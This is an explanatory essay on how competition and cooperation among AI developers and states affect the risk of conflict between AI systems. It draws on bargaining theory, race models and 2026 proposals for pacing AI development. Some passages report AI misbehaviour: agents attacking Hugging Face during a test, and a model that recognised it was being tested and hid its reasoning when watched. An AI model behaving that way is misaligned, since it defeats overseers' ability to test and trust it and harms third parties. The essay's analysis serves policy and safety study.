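# How cooperation between AI developers and between states affects the risk of conflict among AI systems

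## What AI conflict is and how development choices could cause it

AI conflict is a clash between deployed AI systems, or between people or states acting through them, that leaves the parties worse off than they would have been under a deal they could have made. A deployed system is one in use rather than still in training or testing. The subject draws on the decades-old study of war and bargaining and on AI safety research, which has mostly looked at one system at a time.

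AI conflict is a practical matter because of the spread of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own and encounter other agents as they do so. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) noted that groups of agents were already trading million-dollar assets and recommending actions to commanders in battle. Frontier developers, the companies and state projects that build the most capable AI systems of their time, compete with one another. This competition becomes a race when each developer gains by being first and so has a reason to spend less time on safety. The question is whether such competition makes AI conflict more likely, and whether cooperation between developers or between states makes it less likely.

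Hammond and colleagues define conflict broadly, as any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that falls short of the Pareto frontier. In a mixed-motive setting, the parties' goals partly overlap and partly clash. An outcome is on the Pareto frontier if nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. This definition includes wars and lawsuits, but also small tragedies of the commons, such as an assistant booking a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. In each case, the parties missed an outcome that everyone would have preferred. When they miss it by fighting or staying deadlocked, the result is a bargaining failure.

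Several other AI dangers are not conflicts in this sense. If a trading program misreads a price feed and loses its owner's money, that is an accident, with no other party to bargain with. If a criminal has a model write code to rob a bank, that is misuse, because the user intended the harm. A system that escapes its developer's control is in a contest with its overseers, which could happen in a world with only one AI. Collusion is nearly the opposite of conflict, because the systems cooperate too well, for instance by keeping prices high at customers' expense. One of these dangers can lead to another (a runaway system could start a fight between two states), but the remedies differ. Making each system faithful to its owner does not remove the risk of conflict, because faithful systems would still take on their owners' disputes.

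### Why rational sides ever fight

The standard account comes from *Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist Fearon (1995). Both sides know beforehand that war will destroy things. So why don't they agree on roughly what the war would give each of them, and keep what the fighting would have destroyed?

Suppose two sides, A and B, dispute 100 units of something they can divide, such as territory or computing power. Each has a 50% chance of winning a fight and taking everything, and each loses the equivalent of 10 units by fighting, win or lose. A fight is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to each side, so both do at least as well under any split that gives A between 40 and 60. In general, if A wins with probability *p* and fighting loses the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, as shares of the total, both prefer a deal to war when A's share is between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub>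 and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The width of this range is *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. This range exists even when the sides are unequally strong. If both know that A has an 80% chance of winning, A gets between 70 and 90, and B accepts the poor deal because a fight would be worse.

Greed, hostility or the lack of a world government therefore cannot explain a war by themselves. An explanation must also include what kept the two sides from finding a deal in the range, or from trusting that it would hold. Fearon finds two good explanations for this failure.

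One is private information: what one side knows about its own strength or resolve and the other does not. Suppose A believes its chance of winning is 80%, while B believes its own chance is 60%. A will not settle for less than 70, B will not settle for less than 50, and there are only 100 units to share. The deal has disappeared, although it would come back if the two could pool what they know. (Some disagreement is harmless. With these costs a deal survives as long as the two estimates add up to no more than 120%.)

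Rivals can't easily settle a disagreement about their relative strength by talking, because each side gains by exaggerating its strength to get better terms, and sometimes by hiding it to keep the advantage of surprise. Fearon shows in a simple model that merely announcing an intention to fight changes nothing. If A backed off whenever B declared that it would fight, B would declare it whether or not it meant it, so A would learn nothing. A signal carries real information only if it imposes a burden or risk that a bluffer might not accept, as mobilizing troops does, and such signals can bring on the war they were supposed to prevent. His example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at even, provided that Japan attacked at once. Japan had no good way to correct the Russians, who would not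 have believed a boast, and explaining the war plan would have spoiled it. A state whose advantage depends on a software flaw that its rival has not found would be in the same position, since proving the advantage would reveal the flaw.

The other answer is a commitment problem, where a deal fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it later. This can arise even when the two sides agree about everything. Suppose both know that A's chance of winning is 50% now but will soon rise to 90%, and that A can then reopen today's split. After the shift, a fight would be worth 80 to A and 10 − 10 = 0 to B, so B can expect between 0 and 20 from the new bargain. Fighting today is worth 40 to B, so B attacks, even though a lasting 50–50 split would have left both sides better off. A would willingly promise such a split, but B has no reason to believe the promise, because A will later want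 to break it and nobody will be able to stop A.

Could A buy B off in the meantime by handing over everything the dispute yields until the balance shifts? Fearon works this case out over repeated periods. Let *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> be A's chance of winning before and after the shift, *c* B's cost of fighting, and δ the weight that both sides put on each period relative to the one before. B attacks when

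δ*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub> > *c*(1 − δ)²

With the numbers above, and with B's cost equal to a tenth of everything at stake over time, this comes to δ > 0.6, so the bribe works only if the period before the shift accounts for at least 40% of the total value of the dispute. When most of the value lies in the future, as people who expect AI to transform the economy believe it does, no payment today is large enough.

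B attacks here because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept once A is stronger, not because it fears that A will attack later. German leaders in 1914 had a similar worry about Russia's growing army, though Fearon doubts that this worry alone caused the war and thinks it made them more willing to risk one. In the model, the rising side can avoid war and do better for itself by limiting its own new strength, if the other side can see that it has done so.

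An advantage to striking first creates a similar problem. If whoever attacks first wins 65% of the time, each side needs 55 units before it prefers to leave the other alone, and again there are only 100. The literature also offers a third explanation for conflict, a prize that nobody can divide. Fearon finds it less convincing, since the sides can usually add side payments or draw lots. Powell (2006) argues that it is really a commitment problem, because the sides could draw lots for the prize and avoid the losses of war, but the loser may fight anyway.

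Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that AI makes both mechanisms worse because its capabilities are hard to measure and can rise suddenly. He proposes better measurement and a cap on capability gains. His subject is war between AI systems and humanity, so his argument does not settle how well a theory of wars between states applies to AI systems fighting each other. Still, two states trying to judge the quality of each other's AI face the same measurement problem, and probably a worse one, since each is hiding its work. *War Is in the Error Term* contends that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, which leaves the outbreak of any particular war close to a matter of chance. If that is right, developers can use the theory to identify choices that make conflict more likely, but not to predict a particular conflict.

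### What changes when the parties are AI systems

Even very capable AI systems could fight, according to a 2022 taxonomy. This would happen only if there were no outcome that all of them preferred to fighting, or if there were such an outcome but they lacked the means to reach it.

Private information and commitment problems fall under the lack of means. AI might help with both, because a program could in principle open itself to inspection or bind itself to a promise in ways that a government cannot. The taxonomy lists two obstacles. Adopting such tools early in a competitive transition may be risky, since openness exposes weaknesses. Proving how a very complicated program will behave may also be too hard computationally, even for another very capable program.

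The taxonomy's two remaining causes could lead to conflict even if AI systems were fully open with each other and could make promises they were certain to keep. The first is miscoordination, in which each system settles on terms that would be fine if the other accepted them, but the two sets of terms do not match. (Hammond and colleagues use "miscoordination" only for agents that share a single goal, so the literature uses the word in two senses.) The second is a preference for conflict itself, such as spite or a taste for risk, which a system might pick up in training without anyone intending it.

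In the 100-unit example, if each side cares half as much about the other's losses as about its own gains, the range of acceptable splits shrinks from 20 units to under 7. The range vanishes only when each side cares more about hurting the other than about helping itself. Mild spite is therefore dangerous mostly in combination with something else, such as a modest disagreement about the odds of winning, too small to prevent a deal had the range been wider. If two thoroughly spiteful systems did fight, neither would regret it by its own values, but the people they act for would, so the fight would still count as AI conflict.

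### Agreements that need policing and agreements that do not

Cooperation between developers can mean very different things, as two small games show. In each cell of the tables below, A's payoff comes first and B's second. The argument depends only on how each player's payoffs rank.

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual cooperation. Let the players be two developers who can take care over safety or hurry:

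| | B takes care | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A hurries | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B takes care, A gets 4 by hurrying and 3 by taking care. If B hurries, A gets 2 by hurrying and 1 by taking care. A does better by hurrying in either case, and so does B, so both hurry and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by both taking care.

In a coordination game the players want to make matching choices but may disagree about which match is best. The textbook case is Bach or Stravinsky, where two friends want to go to a concert together and have different tastes:

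| | B chooses Bach | B chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses Bach | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A chooses Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Suppose the players of each game reach an agreement. Two developers who have promised to take care can each still gain by secretly hurrying, so the promise is unreliable unless each can check that the other is keeping it and cheating is penalized. Two friends who have agreed on Bach need no such safeguards, because even though B prefers Stravinsky, going there alone would reduce B's payoff from 2 to 0. Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, drew attention to this contrast because scholars of international cooperation had been treating every problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, applies it to AI developers and says that an agreement to make their systems compatible, meaning able to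 reach agreements with one another, would be largely self-enforcing.

That is only partly encouraging, because somebody still has to give way on the terms. If the friends go to a concert every month, B can insist on Stravinsky and sit alone for one evening. B loses 2 that evening, but if A then gives in, B gains 1 every month afterwards and makes up the loss in two months. The longer the arrangement will last, the stronger the temptation to hold out. Most real agreements also contain both games. As Fearon (1998) points out in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, states must first bargain over terms and then enforce them, and the two problems affect each other. The parties to a treaty to slow AI development would have to agree on who slows down and by how much before anyone could check for cheating.

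### Three routes from competition to conflict

Competition could lead to AI conflict by pushing developers to test their systems less. A developer in a hurry may release a system that deceives, threatens or attacks other systems in pursuit of its task, or one that has picked up the spiteful or reckless preferences described above. This risk depends on whether racing reduces safety work and whether the resulting flaws affect how a system treats other systems. The second condition may not hold even if the first does, because a carelessly built system could endanger its own user without being hostile to other systems.

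Conflict could also arise because rivals build their systems separately and keep their methods secret. Such systems may have no shared way of reaching a deal. Torges expects them to differ over what counts as an acceptable bargain, and in the more than 2,500 runs recorded for *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), no agent checked a peer's factual claim unprompted. Extra development time would not obviously help, since two careful developers could each spend years on safety without consulting each other and still release systems that cannot reach a deal.

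The last route is the commitment problem from Fearon's example, with states as the parties. If governments believe that the first country to build AI far beyond human ability will gain a decisive military advantage, a country that is falling behind is in B's position and may strike while it still can. The risk depends heavily on how sudden and lasting the advantage would be, and on whether the country behind could see it coming in time to act. An air raid on a half-finished data center is an ordinary act of war over AI, and it counts as AI conflict only to the extent that the states fight through deployed AI systems. The two may be hard to tell apart in practice, because militaries are already adopting language models for planning, as Hammond and colleagues describe.

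Development choices can lead to conflict in different ways, so a measure that prevents one can leave another unaffected or even make it more likely. For example, if only one country slows AI development, its developers gain time for safety work, but the balance of power shifts toward those who continue.

There are four views on what to do. The first is that developers and states should slow down together. They could do this by pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up, or through an international halt to dangerous advances, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The second is that developers should agree on how their systems will deal with one another, however fast those systems arrive. The third is that a careful developer, or a group of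 allied states, should keep a lead over its rivals that is long enough to leave time for safety and large enough to make fighting it pointless. The fourth is that states can deter each other from racing by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close to a decisive advantage.

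## The case for slowing down together

Developers who would all prefer to be careful may still cut corners if each fears coming second. An agreement to slow down together would remove that fear. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a small mathematical model of the problem.

### A model of the race

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, which measures how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

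Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity, or how much it minds losing to a successful rival. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who builds the AI, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out higher values, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

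Take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by Δ. Suppose the leader chooses safety *s*. The trailing team can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ. If it goes just below that level, it wins and gets about *s* − Δ. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, and the trailing team gets *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking pays when

*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* > Δ/*e*

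The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, its lead divided by enmity, because this is the most careful it can be without the trailing team overtaking it, and being less careful would add unnecessary risk. If its lead is at least as large as the enmity, it chooses complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. The trailing team would have to cut its own safety to 0.2 to win. Winning would then be worth 0.2 to it, the same as losing (0.4 × 0.5). With enmity of 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

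If the two teams could agree to take complete precautions, the leader would still be ahead by 0.2 and would still win. With enmity of 0.5, its payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1, and the trailing team's would rise from 0.2 to 0.5.

The trailing team would have a reason to break the agreement, though. If the leader keeps its promise, the trailing team can win by secretly cutting its safety to just under 0.8, which raises its payoff from 0.5 to almost 0.8. As in the prisoner's dilemma, the teams need some way to check on each other. When enmity is 1, the trailing team gets 0 with or without the agreement, so it has no reason to sign.

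To see what else affects the risk, Armstrong and colleagues let each team's capability fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum µ, with equal probability. A high µ means that skill counts for more than corner-cutting, and this makes every version of the race safer. They then vary what the teams know. With µ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
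|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity between teams makes the race more dangerous, and more teams usually do too. But adding teams can reduce the risk when skill matters a great deal (µ = 5) and each team knows only its own capability. With enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five then cuts the risk from 3% to about 1%, because only weak teams take risks under those conditions and five teams are unlikely to all be weak.

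Teams are safest when they don't know anyone's capability, including their own, because a leader who can see a rival close behind will cut its precautions to stay ahead. This complicates policing a slowdown, since inspections reveal information. But according to the paper, secrecy also makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs. When enmity is low, teams that know everyone's capability can also be safer than teams that know only their own. Inspectors could also confirm that a developer has done its safety work without telling its rivals how strong its model is.

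The percentages are not forecasts, and later models and experiments disagree about how much a shared danger restrains the racers. The model gives a reason to expect close rivals to do less safety work, but it doesn't establish whether less safety work leads to AI conflict. It has a single winner, so it includes no interaction between AI systems.

### How thinner safety work could lead to conflict

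A developer that is short of time will probably test first for the faults its customers would notice. It can easily leave out tests of how its system treats other companies' systems, because those tests require access to the other systems and the harm may fall on people who are not its customers. In *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express, Aditya Sinha makes this point about the agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an OpenAI test in July 2026. The victims were not OpenAI's customers, so customers' choices do not penalize the company for the damage.

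Untested systems could fail to reach deals for ordinary reasons. For example, two negotiating systems might each overrate their own side's chances in a fight and so find no split that both would accept. Each might look fine on its own, but a tester who put them in the same dispute would quickly see the problem.

Good tests also take time to design. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* describes how OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks in 2026 after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. Outside testers found that Astra could tell it was being tested about half the time, and wrote much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. They told OpenAI they could not say whether the model was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway. If a system behaves differently when it is being watched, tests of how it deals with a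 rival's system are no more reliable than other tests.

Racing could also put AI in charge of military and cyber operations too early. Suppose a government believes that its rival has automated its network defenses. Human operators may be too slow to keep up, so the government gives the same job to a system its own experts do not yet trust. Each side now has a system that can retaliate within seconds. If one of them mistakes a routine scan for an attack, the two systems could retaliate against each other several times before an official asks whether the first event was an accident. If human officers made these decisions over an hour instead, they could call the other side or wait before responding.

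This part of the case is conjecture. It also depends on governments as much as on developers, because officials can delegate a task too early even when AI is improving slowly. A slowdown would give them more time to learn what a system does before they have to decide. Competition has damaged safety in other industries. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the Boeing 737 Max, whose limitations Boeing hid under pressure to catch up with Airbus. The resulting deaths were accidental, so the example supports the claim that competition erodes safety, but not that eroded safety leads to conflict.

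### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They wrote that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

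The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed the statement, as did Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, valued it for helping to establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Such knowledge is useful in a race because a developer who would gladly slow down may not know that its rivals would too. The number of signatories later passed 1,300, according to Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, and the official accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic posted messages of support. Fist and Khan find three claims in the statement, namely that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that an option to slow down is a good response. They consider the claims uncertain but serious enough to justify preparations that would do little harm if the fears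 proved exaggerated.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wanted the slowdown itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons he changed his mind that September. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Second, the Hugging Face attack had persuaded him that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

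Amodei's plan has three steps. In the first, every frontier company hosts embedded evaluators, who are outside safety assessors with continuing, employee-like access. According to the Indian Express, they would have desks, badges and company laptops. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, and he committed Anthropic to this step whatever its rivals did. This step also addresses the cheating problem in the model above.

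The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need the government's help, since competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law. The third step is to coordinate with authoritarian governments, chiefly China's. Amodei would begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons, then move on to testing before release and eventually to a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. He thinks a full global pause is unlikely because compliance would be very hard to verify. In the meantime, he wants to keep advanced chips from China and widen the US lead, so his plan also draws on the view that a careful developer should stay ahead.

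Critics of earlier calls for a pause asked what anyone would do with the extra time, and Amodei agrees that in 2023 there was no good answer. Models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone effectively, and studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in the relevant ways, so researchers can study the problem directly. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent it on more disciplined operations, alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and testing. The public would also have longer to decide how to use the technology.

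Only some of this would reduce the risk of AI conflict. Alignment work could remove spite or recklessness from a system, but it would not settle its owner's disputes. Testing would help most if developers used the time to try their systems against one another. TheWrap relays a report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had discussed a standards body to coordinate the testing of different models, which might include tests of this kind.

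The heads of three rival companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, endorsed the essay within hours. Hassabis said the details still needed work, and Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan. Satya Nadella of Microsoft has also said he supports slowing down, according to NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026). Meta did not respond to TheWrap's request for comment.

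Most of these statements are easy to make without meaning them, so by Fearon's reasoning they convey little. Sinha notes that none of the three named a rate of progress. He adds that in August the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI telephoned the US president to stop a proposed self-regulatory body, which they said would entrench the three top labs. Altman's response had more substance because he promised to give evaluators access similar to an employee's.

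*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) called for legislation that would include risk assessments, audits, mandatory embedded evaluators and a waiting period before a company could use a new frontier model to improve later ones. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the US government's official term for AI) had already recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. Amodei suggested a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic adopted a 14-day period for itself, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports, and delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said the delay had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

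How much time would such measures buy? Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated this with a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project:

| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research |
|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | about 2 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | about 2 weeks |
| One six-week delay to initial training | 2 to 3 days |

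The first two estimates assume that the waiting period stays in force throughout the rapid advance, and all three are very uncertain. Still, they are far from the year or two that Amodei hopes for. Lifland thinks many years are necessary, which is longer than the US lead over China, and therefore wants an early pause followed by an international deal. Amodei considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable. Both favor slowing down, but the delay Lifland thinks is necessary is at least several times longer than the one Amodei hopes for.

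### Whether pacing protects the incumbents

A slowdown could suit the companies that are already ahead. David Bellamy, a research scientist at the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models, told NPR that whoever has the strongest model would dominate the market in an industry-wide freeze. He puts his institute's model about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the start-up Cohere, said a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the advantage of the few labs with the most computing power, capital and distribution. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US antitrust law, expects that smaller companies would have to sell to an incumbent or close. Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that they made an illegal deal to slow AI development.

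The worry is older than the pacing proposals. Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), in *The Little Tech Agenda*, called bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* similarly argues that only large, established companies could bear the cost of the new rules under Amodei's plan.

Bellamy's complaint is a strong one against a freeze that would stop every company at once and preserve the gaps between them, but Amodei has not proposed such a freeze. If a limit applies only to the most capable models, companies behind the frontier can carry on until they reach it, and the leaders lose some of their advantage. The cost of compliance is a harder problem. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to serve as an evaluator, which a start-up could not afford. Legislators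 could pay for the evaluators or exempt small developers, although an exemption would have to end before a developer reached the frontier.

Letting competitors catch up can also make development less safe. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, if the leader's lead shrinks from 0.2 to 0.1 while enmity stays at 0.5, its safety falls from 0.4 to 0.2. A limit that lets competitors catch up could therefore leave a closer and more dangerous race if it lapsed. In most cases, having fewer teams also makes development safer in the model, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. The consolidation that critics fear might therefore improve safety, but the model leaves out high prices and what a few very powerful companies might do with their position.

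Critics also question Amodei's motives, since his essay appeared two months before Anthropic sold shares to the public. The analyst Carolina Milanesi told TheWrap that investors were paying for the company's safety credibility and that such an essay reinforced it. Sinha replies that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March, and that a company does not usually capture a regulator that is punishing it. This answers the critics only partly, because the Pentagon would not necessarily write or enforce the rules on pacing. The proposal could still be good even if it serves Anthropic's interests.

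The evaluators' independence is a more serious concern. Bank examiners work for the regulator, as Sinha observes, whereas an AI company invites its own evaluators and keeps a limited power to redact what they write. The American Conservative traces part of the funding for METR, the nonprofit that evaluates Anthropic, to a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Zvi Mowshowitz supports embedded evaluators, but he says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given them the full access they were promised, partly to protect intellectual property. A law could require companies to give access, as Amodei now proposes, and could also let a public agency choose the evaluators.

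### How hard it would be to agree

No company wants to slow down first, because delay gives its rivals a chance to take customers, investors and researchers. 80,000 Hours points to a 2025 change in OpenAI's safety framework, which says the company may relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, doubts that the obstacles are as large as people assume. Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all say that AI poses an enormous risk. They are also rich, clever and well connected, and one of them has been a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game about making and breaking alliances. Grace suggests that if all four wanted to pause together, they could probably do it, and that they might be able to reason with China's leader or offer him something he wants.

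Grace wrote in April, and by mid-September three of the four had publicly backed the fourth, which suggests that agreement in principle was easier than many had thought. But they did not agree to pause, so nobody has tested Grace's main claim. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic released a new model ten days after the essay. In October, Anthropic told prospective investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

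Governments were less receptive. "Whoever wins with AI wins," President Trump told reporters. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, quotes China's Global Times, which called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. Both reactions suggest that enmity, as the model defines it, is close to 1, the level at which the trailing side gains nothing from an agreement. But Susan Rice, national security adviser under President Obama, has called for a negotiated freeze with China until both governments can be sure of keeping control of leading systems.

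Even parties willing to slow down would need something they could measure. Nathan Lambert, a writer on AI, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the AI frontier. Sinha compares Amodei's speed limit unfavorably with the Cold War agreements that capped missiles, which satellites could count. From outside, a data center where an AI is training its successor looks just like one where it is answering users' questions. Embedded evaluators could tell the difference, but only in companies and countries that let them in.

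The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is a more modest precedent. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, but allowed underground tests because other countries could not detect them that way. Compliance with some of Amodei's narrower proposals would be similarly easy to check. If two governments agreed that publicly available models must refuse to help with biological weapons, each could test the other country's models by asking them for such help.

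## Why well-behaved systems built apart could still clash

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that tries to prevent suffering on a vast scale, argues that careful development is not enough to prevent AI conflict, even though slowing down gives developers more time for safety work. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) sets out a research program on how powerful actors equipped with AI might fail to cooperate. The program covers people using powerful but narrow AI tools as well as systems that act on their own. Clifton expects failed bargains to cause greater losses as the bargainers become more powerful.

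In an overview of its work, the Center on Long-Term Risk also lists misreading the other side's actions as a cause of conflict. In 1983, for example, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported a missile launch, and the officer Stanislav Petrov had to judge whether the warning was real. Of the causes on the group's list, only a lack of interest in finding a deal or a wish to do harm could be a failure of alignment. The others could affect even aligned systems, which do what their developers want.

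### The Cuban Missile Crisis with wiser leaders

Torges illustrates the argument with the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The US and Soviet governments were both aligned with human values in at least one respect, since each would have considered total nuclear war a moral catastrophe and would probably have preferred even complete surrender. They still came to the brink of war because they had trouble striking a bargain. Torges adds that superintelligent versions of Kennedy and Khrushchev might have had trouble too.

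The real Kennedy and Khrushchev did reach a deal, so the crisis is evidence of how close two sane governments can come to disaster, not of what happens when bargaining fails. It fits Fearon's account fairly well, because each government was unsure how far the other would go. Cleverer leaders with better information might have reached a deal more easily. Torges makes the more ambitious claim that two problems would remain however skilled the bargainers were. Each side may insist on a different reasonable agreement, and the two sides may start with different beliefs about each other's threats.

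### When two fair rules disagree

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, use a lopsided version of the concert game. If both friends choose Bach, A gets 4 and B gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, they get nothing. Three well-known rules for choosing a fair outcome give three different answers:

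| Rule | Recommended choice | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the total as large as possible (utilitarian) | Bach | 4 | 1 |
| Do the best for whoever is worse off (egalitarian) | Stravinsky | 2 | 2 |
| Make the product of the two payoffs as large as possible (Nash) | Toss a coin | 3 on average | 1.5 on average |

All three rules are impartial, because swapping the players' names would not change what they recommend. Impartiality excludes some demands. If one concert gave the friends 15 and 10 and the other gave them 1 and 11, no impartial rule would recommend the second. In the ordinary concert game, where the payoffs are 3 and 2 or 2 and 3, every impartial rule allows a fair coin toss. The three rules give different results when the two sides are in different positions, as they are in most real disputes.

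Torges considers a dispute over territory in which one side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer and a refusal means war. Suppose that systems A and B act for neighboring countries that both claim a river with 100 units of water, and that 70% of the people live in A's country. A's developer trained it to give every person an equal share, so it offers B 30 units. B's developer trained it to give every country an equal share and to refuse anything below 50, so B refuses and the countries fight. If each has an even chance of winning the whole river and loses the equivalent of 30 units by fighting, each gets 50 − 30 = 20 units on average. Both countries would have done better if B had accepted 30 or A had offered 50. Neither rule is greedy or odd, and the US Congress uses both, giving states seats by population in the House and equal seats in the Senate.

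B refused, knowing that this meant war, because it had a firm policy of refusing unfair offers. The policy protects B because if A knew that B would take anything better than a fight, A could offer 21. Torges suggests that a system could acquire such a policy through training that resembles evolution, by copying human examples, or because its developer installed it on purpose.

A would have offered 50 if it had known about B's policy in time, since 50 is better than 20. Openness would have helped here, but it also rewards whichever side binds itself first. Clifton compares this to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but if both do it at once, they crash. AI systems or their owners might similarly hurry to make binding demands before the other side does,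 which Clifton calls a commitment race. Watching each other could help the two sides avoid binding themselves at the same time. But a driver has less reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver can't see it, so secrecy can sometimes be safer.

The example is very simple, and real adversaries might fight a little and then resume negotiating. Torges replies that very destructive weapons or irrevocable commitments could prevent a second round of talks. Other realistic details, such as uncertainty about the other side's strength, would probably make failure more likely.

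### When each side starts from different beliefs

Suppose A demands 20 units from B and threatens an attack that would make B lose 100. B does not know whether A has bound itself to attack if B refuses or is bluffing. B should give in if it thinks the chance that A is serious is above 20%, because its expected loss from refusing is then more than 20 units.

A expects B to put that chance at 40%, so it expects B to pay and commits to attacking if B refuses. But B puts the chance at 10%, which makes its expected loss from refusing only 10, so B refuses and A attacks. The attack would not have happened if both had used the same one of these estimates. At 40%, B would have given in to the extortion and paid, while at 10%, A would have foreseen the refusal and had no reason to make the threat.

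Torges calls this the prior selection problem. A prior is what someone believes before seeing the evidence. The standard theory of bargaining with private information assumes that each side knows the other's priors, but separately built systems may not know each other's. A learning system's priors could depend on the random numbers its training started from or the opponents it happened to face in training.

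Experience does not necessarily correct a system's mistaken beliefs about another system. Clifton explains in *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* that several different models of another agent may fit the same observations. For example, system A can make the same threat whether or not it is bluffing, and system B can find out only by refusing. Frequent small disputes would give B some evidence about A's habits, so the problem is probably worst for rare threats with very high stakes.

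### Why separate training makes a mismatch likelier

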